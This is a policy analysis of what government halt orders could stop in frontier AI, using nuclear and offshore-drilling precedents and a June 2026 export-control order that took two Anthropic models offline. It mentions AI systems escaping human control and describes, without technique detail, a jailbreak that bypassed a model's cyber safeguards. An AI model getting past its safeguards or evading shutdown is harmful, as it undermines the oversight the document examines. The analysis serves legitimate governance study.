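# What a Regulatory Halt Order Could Practically Stop in Frontier AI

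## What a halt order is and what it would have to act on

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop a named activity. In frontier AI, that activity might be training a new model, selling access to a finished one, or using an unreleased model within the company that built it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

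The reasons for wanting such a power have become more concrete. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds the risks that AI systems escape human control and that an AI arms race ends in war. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a frontier service, when a letter from the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days.

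A halt order comes from one government and binds only the people and companies that government can reach. Fines and voluntary pauses are not halt orders, since a company can pay a fine and carry on, or end a voluntary pause when it likes. Barnett and colleagues use "halt" more broadly, to mean a coordinated worldwide stop to the advance of AI capabilities.

### Permission withheld, permission revoked, and the emergency command

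A government can withhold permission before an activity starts, but only where a law already forbids the activity without permission. The large practical advantage is that nobody has to switch anything off. Delay also hurts applicants, so they have a reason to supply evidence. The difficulty in AI is deciding at what stage to require permission. A regulator that rules on training has to decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. If it rules on release instead, it can test the model, but by then the model already exists and the developer's staff may have used it for months.

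The government can suspend or revoke a permission that a company already holds. By then customers and staff depend on the activity, and the company has more to lose and more grounds to contest the decision. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a legal analysis of proposed US model licensing, concludes that procedural due process requires the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without fair procedure, so the point at which a developer acquires that interest would help determine how much notice and what kind of hearing it could demand.

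An emergency command does not depend on any earlier permission for the activity. The activity was lawful until the command arrived, and the official who gives it must find the authority in an existing statute. Such a command can be very fast, but the argument over the evidence tends to come afterwards, when the service is already down.

Real orders can mix these forms. Under US export control law, an export licence requirement bars a named item from going to foreign persons or places without government permission. The law professor Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. An activity that needed no licence can then need one the same day, and the company has to stop because it doesn't have one. The order is formally a withheld permission but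 works as an emergency command. The requirement can also apply inside the country, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An engineer from abroad who opens a controlled file in a San Francisco office can therefore trigger the requirement.

### From training run to download

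A model begins with a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce or improve its weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and a frontier model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The EU's extra duties for models with "systemic risk" start at a tenth of that, 10^25, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

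Computation on this scale needs large data centres, which the developer often rents. A company that owns or rents out the chips and buildings is a compute provider. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. During a run on rented machines, the developer's engineers control the software and can stop the computation by ending the job. The compute provider controls the hardware and the power supply, and can stop the computation by closing the account or cutting the electricity. However, the provider may not know which of its customer's jobs is the training run, so it might have to stop the others too.

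During training, engineers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that they do not lose the whole run if hardware fails. A stopped run therefore leaves its latest checkpoint in storage, and whoever holds that file can resume training later or in another data centre. A checkpoint is also a working model, though a less finished one.

Training does not end at a clear point. After the main run, called pre-training, developers keep adjusting the model with smaller or more specialised runs, known together as post-training. These include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. SB 53 adds the computing used for all of this to the original total. European Commission guidelines likewise treat later development by the same company as part of one model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after the model goes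 on sale, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). An order to "stop training" a model would have to specify whether it covered improvements the developer makes after launch.

The finished weights are computer files. The developer keeps them on its own storage or in rented data centres, and any cloud company that hosts the model also has them on its servers. An order to destroy the weights is much weaker than an order to stop using them on a known group of machines, because it is hard to prove that no copies remain, even though deleting any one of them is easy.

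Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. The developer's own employees are usually the first to use a model this way. This internal use covers research, coding and testing, whether or not the company ever releases the model. The developer can end it by withdrawing its employees' access, and the data centre's operator could end it by shutting down the machines. Customers would not notice if either failed to comply with a halt order.

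Outsiders reach the model through a consumer app or an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Users receive answers but not the weights. Rozenshtein concludes that an export control on the weights alone would therefore not affect ordinary API customers. The developer can refuse requests from one account, one country or everyone, though it can only sort users by what it knows about them. It can also leave the service running and block certain kinds of answer. How well that works depends on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass them.

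Some developers release the model itself. Dean Ball's draft statute on AI separates hosted inference, the API arrangement just described, from several ways of doing this. An open-weights release lets anyone download and run the weights, an open-source release adds the code and training data under an open licence, and on-device distribution puts the model on the user's own phone or computer. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but it cannot switch off copies already on other people's machines. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether shutting down one that has spread widely across personal computers is technically feasible at all.

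### The four activities

A halt order in frontier AI could target four activities: training, deployment to outsiders, internal use, and the running of weights that the developer has already released. Barnett and colleagues instead divide the field into restrictions on training, inference and post-training. That division makes sense for an engineer, but for a regulator it combines activities that the law keeps separate. A customer's request, an employee's experiment and a stranger's use of a downloaded copy are all inference, but a different person has to act to stop each of them.

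Existing statutes draw some of these distinctions. SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. An order against deployment in this sense would close the public service, while the company's staff and outside testers could keep using the model. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

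A developer can also use a finished model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so an order that stopped training but not internal use would let part of the work continue. The chips that train a model can also serve it to customers. Barnett and colleagues list a possible remedy, chips that could run models but not train them efficiently, though these would still take significant effort to bring into use. Until such chips are common, cutting power to a data centre would stop everything running there, including hospital software if the building is shared.

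### No operating licence to revoke

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to hold a licence to train or operate a frontier model. In the US, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that nothing in that part of it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In the EU, *Article 52* of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. That notice may fall due during a training run, but the article does not require the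 developer to wait for approval. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can later ask the developer to restrict the model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it.

State laws work by disclosure. Under California's SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers that breach the act face fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek in court. The act doesn't create a permit that California could revoke, and the only injunctions it provides for protect whistleblowers. New York and Illinois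 have followed the same pattern of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, according to IAPP's *The New Frontier*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires developers to be able to shut a model down fully; an earlier Californian bill with that requirement was vetoed.

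Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement that grew out of the June executive order "de facto" licensing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the framework was reportedly completed in early August and notes that the administration declined to publish it. Conner may well be right about the pressure on developers, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill may wait for approval that no statute requires. But informal approval gives officials no license to revoke, and if a developer went ahead without it, the government would still need some other law to stop the model.

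Governments have so far relied on existing laws written for other purposes. The June executive order left federal agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Italy's regulator has used data-protection law. Export rules have to be written in terms of foreign persons and controlled technology, and privacy rules in terms of personal data, even if the official is worried about what the model can do. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to write a framework with proper standards and a defined process.

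### Six questions to ask of any halt

These orders rest on such different laws that their legal labels are a poor guide to how much they stopped. What each order named is a more useful starting point. An order may have named a particular model, a class of users, a file of weights or an amount of computing, and each choice leaves different things uncovered. For instance, an order that names one model does not obviously cover its successor.

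The second point is who had to act. One developer with central control of its servers can comply in a way that thousands of people with downloaded copies cannot, though an order addressed to the developer may still depend on a cloud company also acting. Who had to act largely determines the third point, how fast the activity stopped. The relevant time runs from the order's arrival to the end of the activity, regardless of when the company made its announcement.

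The fourth question is which activities continued. A developer can close a public service while still using the model heavily inside the company, training its next model, and running an older model that does most of the same things.

A regulator would also need to check compliance. Customers can tell when an API has stopped working, but internal use and training leave few public traces, so checking those would require inspectors, records or employees willing to talk. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues judged that periodic inspections of data centres faced no technological hurdle. They gave their lowest readiness rating to monitoring the chips' work through software or through features built into the hardware.

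The last question is what ended the halt. The company may have fixed the fault, a court may have intervened, or the two sides may have struck a bargain. If an order doesn't state the conditions for lifting it, the developer has to guess what would satisfy the government, and outsiders have no way to tell whether the danger has passed.

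## Stopping a reactor and stopping an offshore platform

Regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil have clear legal authority to stop work, and they have used it. Detailed records cover two American halts from the first order to the restart, one at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant in 1987 and the other across the deepwater Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

### Peach Bottom, 1987

The Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station had two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, each able to supply about 1,100 megawatts of electricity. The Philadelphia Electric Company ran them under licences from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received a tip that control room operators were sleeping on duty. A week later the agency ordered the company to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling,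 and the order kept it shut.

Investigators found that for at least five months control room staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties, particularly on the night shift. Their supervisors knew or should have known. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency issued the order because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. No equipment failure prompted the order, and the standard did not require the NRC to show that an accident was likely. The agency had tried milder measures first. An NRC inspector saw a reactor operator apparently asleep in June 1985, and by mid-1986 the agency had imposed or proposed four fines for violations that involved staff errors.

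The company could not restart either reactor until the NRC approved a detailed plan for running the plant safely. It submitted a first plan in August 1987. In October the NRC's staff stopped reviewing it, because the plan neither addressed the company's failure to spot its own problems nor connected the proposed remedies to the causes of those problems. The company then put all its nuclear work under a single executive, and in March 1988 its chairman and its president retired. The NRC accepted a revised plan in October 1988 and sent a team in February 1989 to check whether the company had carried it out. In April the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to allow a restart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

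The NRC restored permission to operate in stages. Its *Modification of Requirements of Order* (1989) let Unit 2 run at up to 35 percent of full power so that the company could demonstrate its changes on a working reactor. Unit 2 returned to service on 22 May and reached full power on 4 August. Philadelphia Electric Company's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Unit 2 Startup Report* (1989) puts the outage at 774 days, including the refuelling that began two weeks before the order. The NRC ended the order's last requirements on 5 October 1989, two and a half years after issuing it, while Unit 3 was still shut down.

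The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mainly for plant modifications and replacement electricity, the Los Angeles Times reported. The company's share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history, made up at most half a percent of that total. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a review by Congress's audit office, judged the NRC's handling of the restart reasonable but found that the agency had no set criteria for restart. The company had spent two years trying to meet a standard that the NRC was still partly working out.

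Several things made the order easy to enforce. The NRC had to oversee only one licensed company at one site, and nobody can move a reactor to another state. The agency also stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The senior resident inspector at Peach Bottom, T. P. Johnson, led the special restart inspection in spring 1989, according to the NRC's *Combined Inspection 50-277/89-15; 50-278/89-15* (1989). A large reactor cannot run unnoticed, because its output goes onto the electricity grid. Inspectors could record reactor power day by day, which made a 35 percent limit practical.

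Inspection was less effective at detecting problems with staff conduct. Staff slept in the control room for months at a plant under regular NRC inspection before a tip led to the shutdown. The order stopped the reactors from running, but most other activity at the site could continue. The company finished loading fuel into Unit 2 three months after the order and completed 217 modifications to that unit and shared equipment during the outage.

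### Heat after the shutdown

Control rods end a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms in the fuel remain radioactive and keep giving off heat, known as decay heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts it at roughly 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2 percent after an hour and 1 percent after a day.

Those percentages apply to thermal power, meaning all the heat the reactor makes, of which about a third becomes electricity. A reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, slightly smaller than a Peach Bottom unit, gives these figures:

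| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water it could boil away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 7% | 210 MW | 93 kg per second |
| One hour | 2% | 60 MW | 27 kg per second |
| One day | 1% | 30 MW | 13 kg per second |

The last column assumes water already at boiling point and normal pressure, where turning a kilogram into steam takes about 2.26 megajoules. A day after shutdown, the fuel could still boil away more than 1,100 tonnes of water every 24 hours. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, gives slightly lower figures, 6 to 7 percent at first and under 1 percent within a day, but someone would still have to keep cooling the fuel for a long time. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out their cooling, and three cores melted.

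The NRC therefore told Philadelphia Electric to keep both units in cold shutdown, a state in which the reactor's water stays below its boiling point. The company also had to explain how it would follow the safety rules in that state. The regulator had lost confidence in the plant's operators and managers, but it still needed them to look after the reactors.

### The 2010 drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started a spill that lasted almost three months. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month halt to drilling new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific. The Minerals Management Service, the agency then in charge of offshore drilling, put the order into effect through its *Notice to Lessees and Operators of Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2010), which defined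 deepwater as anything over 500 feet.

Rigs were drilling 33 permitted wells in the Gulf at the time, and the agency sent a letter to the operator of each. A half-drilled well can be dangerous if a crew simply leaves it, so crews had to carry on to the "next safe opportunity", secure the well, and then close or temporarily abandon it. Operators had until 5 p.m. on 1 June to submit their plans for doing so.

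The moratorium stopped deepwater drilling, but oil production from finished wells continued. It did not affect the Gulf's 591 producing deepwater wells or its more than 4,500 shallow-water wells, according to a US inter-agency report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010). The notice also exempted emergency relief wells, including the two for the BP spill, and work to maintain existing wells. The moratorium reduced output only gradually, by delaying new wells. The report estimated a loss of about 31,000 barrels a day in late 2010, rising to about 82,000 in 2011.

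Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels for the rigs, sued on 7 June along with about 40 other companies. On 22 June a federal judge blocked the moratorium, concluding that the government had probably acted arbitrarily (Feldman, 2010, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*). The government's safety report had discussed the risks of drilling beyond 1,000 feet, but the order applied from 500 feet. The government had not analysed the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed inspection since the explosion. The judge compared this to treating all airplanes as dangerous because one was. The government also had not considered suspending rigs one at a time until each met the new rules. The report implied that a panel of engineers had endorsed its recommendations, but five of them publicly opposed a blanket moratorium.

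The ruling had little effect on offshore drilling. Salazar's department told its staff not to enforce the moratorium, but he announced the same day that he would issue a new one. Six days later, an official repeated this at a meeting with the industry. According to *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), the later appeal, one company lawyer took it as a signal not to spend money on resuming work. The appeals court refused the government's request to suspend the injunction, partly because there was no sign that drilling was about to restart.

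On 12 July Salazar replaced the order with another that Southwick found to be the same "in scope and substance". Salazar (2010), in *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, defined the halt by equipment instead of depth. It covered wells whose blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency, sat on the seabed or on a floating rig. He also justified the halt much more fully, arguing that nobody yet knew why the Deepwater Horizon had failed, that the industry had no reliable way to contain a deepwater blowout, and that the BP spill was using the clean-up equipment a second spill would need.

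Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks before it was due to expire. Before drilling, each operator still had to show that it could get containment equipment promptly after a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that it complied with the new rules, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar: Deepwater Drilling May Resume*. Feldman later held the government in contempt and approved about $530,000 in the companies' legal fees and costs. The appeals court reversed this in 2013 because the injunction had barred enforcement of the May order but had not forbidden the government to write a new one, a gap that a regulator's order can also have.

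### Piper Alpha and the prohibition notice

Stopping one installation may not be enough when others feed into it. On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform operated by Occidental in the British North Sea, starting a disaster that killed 167 people. An operator in the control room pressed the emergency stop, but two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, shared Piper Alpha's oil export pipeline and continued pumping. This maintained the pressure in the shared line, so oil kept escaping from Piper Alpha's damaged pipework into the fire. The heat then burst the high-pressure gas pipelines connected to the platform.

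Piper Alpha's emergency stop could not stop the pumps on Claymore and Tartan, the platforms connected to it, so someone on each platform had to decide to shut down. Both had working controls and managers who could have stopped production. Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised those managers as badly prepared for an emergency on a connected platform.

British inspectors can stop dangerous work with a prohibition notice under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. An inspector needs only to believe that an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury, even if nobody has broken a safety rule. The notice describes the risk and forbids the person in control of the activity to continue until the risk has been remedied. The inspector can make it take effect immediately or at the end of a stated period. The recipient has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice stays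 in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. Ignoring the notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

This procedure would suit an AI emergency because the halt stays in force while the two sides dispute it, and the recipient knows from the start what has to change. But it binds only the person in control of the activity. A notice served on Piper Alpha's operator about that platform alone would not have stopped production on Tartan, which a different company ran.

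### How AI compares

The NRC always knew where Unit 3 was, but a frontier developer can resume a training run elsewhere from a checkpoint, so an order that named only a building would be easy to get around. A better order would name the developer and the model and cover anywhere the developer might resume the work. The regulator would then have several sites to watch.

Nuclear fuel is also much easier to account for than model weights. Philadelphia Electric replaced 272 fuel bundles in Unit 2 during the outage and could list them by type. Moving a bundle leaves an empty space, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing.

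The danger that remains after a shutdown also changes differently over time. A reactor's decay heat is most dangerous at the beginning, when operators must act to control it, but it then falls on a predictable schedule that a regulator can plan around. A leftover copy of a model needs no such control and does nothing until somebody runs it. Newer models may overtake a copy that escapes the order, but it will be just as capable a year later, so the regulator has to keep track of who might still hold one.

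A reactor running in breach of an order would be detectable from the grid, but a developer's internal use of a model has no outward sign. The data centre's electricity use might not help much in detecting it, because the same chips could be running a permitted model. At Peach Bottom, the NRC could easily measure reactor power, but it learned what was happening on the night shift from an informant. Enforcing a halt on internal use could also depend on informants.

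The drilling moratorium suggests that an order halting only AI training would leave finished models in service, just as finished wells kept producing oil. Most users would notice no change until an expected new model was not released. That might be acceptable if the government feared what the next model could do, but it would not help if the danger came from the current one. The problem at Piper Alpha could also recur if the developer closed its own API while a cloud company kept serving the same model, so an emergency order would need to reach both companies at once.

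In some respects, AI is easier to stop than a reactor or an offshore platform. A developer can take a hosted model offline within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, without having to cool a core or seal a well. Engineers can halt a training run after saving a checkpoint and lose very little work. A sudden stop can still hurt people who rely on the service, but the machinery does not need a slow, supervised shutdown. Regulators could therefore use short halts while they investigate, which would make little sense at a nuclear plant.

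However, an AI service is as easy to restart as it is to stop. Drilling companies were legally free to resume for the 20 days between the injunction and the second moratorium, but they had good reason not to, because bringing a rig back into operation was expensive and another order was coming. An AI developer with the weights ready on its servers could reopen its service the same afternoon, so if a court suspended a badly explained order, the government could not count on the halt lasting while it wrote a better one.

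## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 2026

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic took effect within five hours and lasted 18 days. It cut off public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 but did not affect most of the company's other work. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

### From launch to restoration

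Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for everyone else and had extra safeguards meant to stop users from finding and exploiting software flaws with it. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

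Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the upcoming launch several times and that officials did not object. A similar source in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) claimed that the government had approved the release, though no law required its approval.

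On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration started early that day and spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. According to Politico's reconstruction, as summarised by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was on three calls with officials including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent,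 and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to a withdrawal.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's first call.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic restored access through those companies.

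### Why an order about foreign nationals closed the service to everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He did not order a general shutdown. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States.

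A ban based on location would have been easier to apply. A company can estimate where users are from their internet connections, and Anthropic already blocked access from inside China. Citizenship is much harder to determine. A French engineer in Chicago and an American at the next desk connect from the same building and may share an employer's account. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, any answer sent to the wrong person might have been a breach, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

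Anthropic therefore closed the models to Americans in order to comply. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) allows that the closure may also have served a political purpose, and it certainly made the order more conspicuous. But it is hard to see what else the company could have done that evening. By its own account, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and verifying their nationalities would have taken far longer than five hours.

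A narrower response was more feasible for Mythos 5, because only a few organisations had it and each could in principle have checked its own staff's nationality. When Lutnick partly reopened the model on 26 June, he exempted the organisations on his list and their foreign employees, without asking for such checks. After two weeks, at least for those organisations, he had replaced a nationality test with a list of approved customers, which a developer can enforce.

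### What stopped and what carried on

All public access to both models stopped, through Anthropic's apps and the API. The shutdown also affected people the government did not want to disarm. Allied countries lost a tool they had been using for cyber defence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The order could not retrieve answers that users had already received in the three days after the launch.

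Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, as Kahn reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Every rival's models stayed online too. An administration official told Axios that no other model threatened national security because none reached the level of Mythos. Customers therefore lost the most capable model but could move much of their work to the next most capable one.

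Under the order, Anthropic employees who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents could no longer use either model. Rozenshtein warned at the time that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees only for Mythos 5. They remained subject to the licence requirement for Fable 5 for another four days.

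The licence requirement did not bar American employees from using the models. At least some internal use almost certainly continued, because Anthropic spent the halt reviewing the Amazon report and building a new safeguard for Fable 5. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. All of this would be difficult to do without running the model. Nobody outside Anthropic could see whether its foreign engineers had stopped using the model.

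The order did not stop training either. An American engineer who trains a model on American servers does not export anything. Lutnick named two finished models and set no limit on computing power, so Anthropic could continue improving them or work on a successor. The most likely obstacle was staffing, because giving a foreign colleague the weights of either model would probably count as a deemed export. A team that continued training from those weights might have had to leave some of its members out. Mayer Brown notes that, on a broad reading of the letter, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could need licences. Anthropic's statements of 12 and 30 June mention no interruption to training.

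Anthropic also kept the weights. The order restricted sending them abroad or releasing them to foreign persons but did not require the company to delete them or hand them over, so Anthropic could reopen Fable 5 the day after the controls ended. If Anthropic had refused to comply, the order would have let the government threaten penalties but given it no technical way to switch the models off.

### The dispute over the evidence

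David Sacks, who used to be the administration's AI czar and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, set out the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes the post in detail. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos 5. He said officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

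Sacks said he believed this after talking with people inside and outside government, so his account is informed but second-hand. Senior White House officials also called the controls a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). According to the Politico account, Cairncross and Bessent had cited a National Security Agency review of Amazon's findings as proof of the danger. The government has not published that review.

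Lutnick's letter formally justified the order on different grounds, citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Semafor's report rests on only one source, so it is weak support for the order.

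Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control and called it proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

Anthropic's defence was that the jailbreak had revealed very little. The Amazon researchers' method got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same:

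- Many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
- All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

The company concluded that the method had unlocked routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked only as a precaution, but none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Its first statement, on 12 June, had described only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its fuller account on 30 June mentioned the exploit code.

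Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Anthropic's comparison is the most concrete evidence either side has published, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it on the same models. But it covers only what Amazon's researchers found. Someone with more time might have used the same method to get something worse out of Fable 5, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in concluding that they could not. Still, Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If that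 is a fair summary, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency that could not wait for a second day of talks.

The two sides were also applying different tests of danger. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes an "incremental-risk" approach, which considers how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do, from a "capability-based" approach, under which a dangerous ability is enough, whatever else is available. Anthropic's results from weaker models matter a great deal under the incremental-risk test but hardly at all under the capability-based one.

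Hoefer takes the second test seriously because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This argument is strongest for weights, which people can copy and keep, and weaker for a hosted model like Fable 5. Anthropic could have shut Fable 5 down just as easily on Saturday or Monday, though a user might have obtained attack code in the meantime. A rule based on capability would also have to cover other models with the same ability, but the government did not restrict those.

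### What ended the halt

Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice", and officials gave different accounts of what would end it. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could work on the first condition but had no control over the second. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from the office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide.

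Anthropic's technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic trained it to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report and says it blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The system was already cautious, and the classifier causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a rate for these, so it is hard to judge how much usefulness customers lost.

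The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Even a 1 percent failure rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors accounts for patterns of misuse.

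Anthropic also made several commitments to the government. It promised officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help run tests. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly, share new safeguards for independent testing, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work on a voluntary industry standard.

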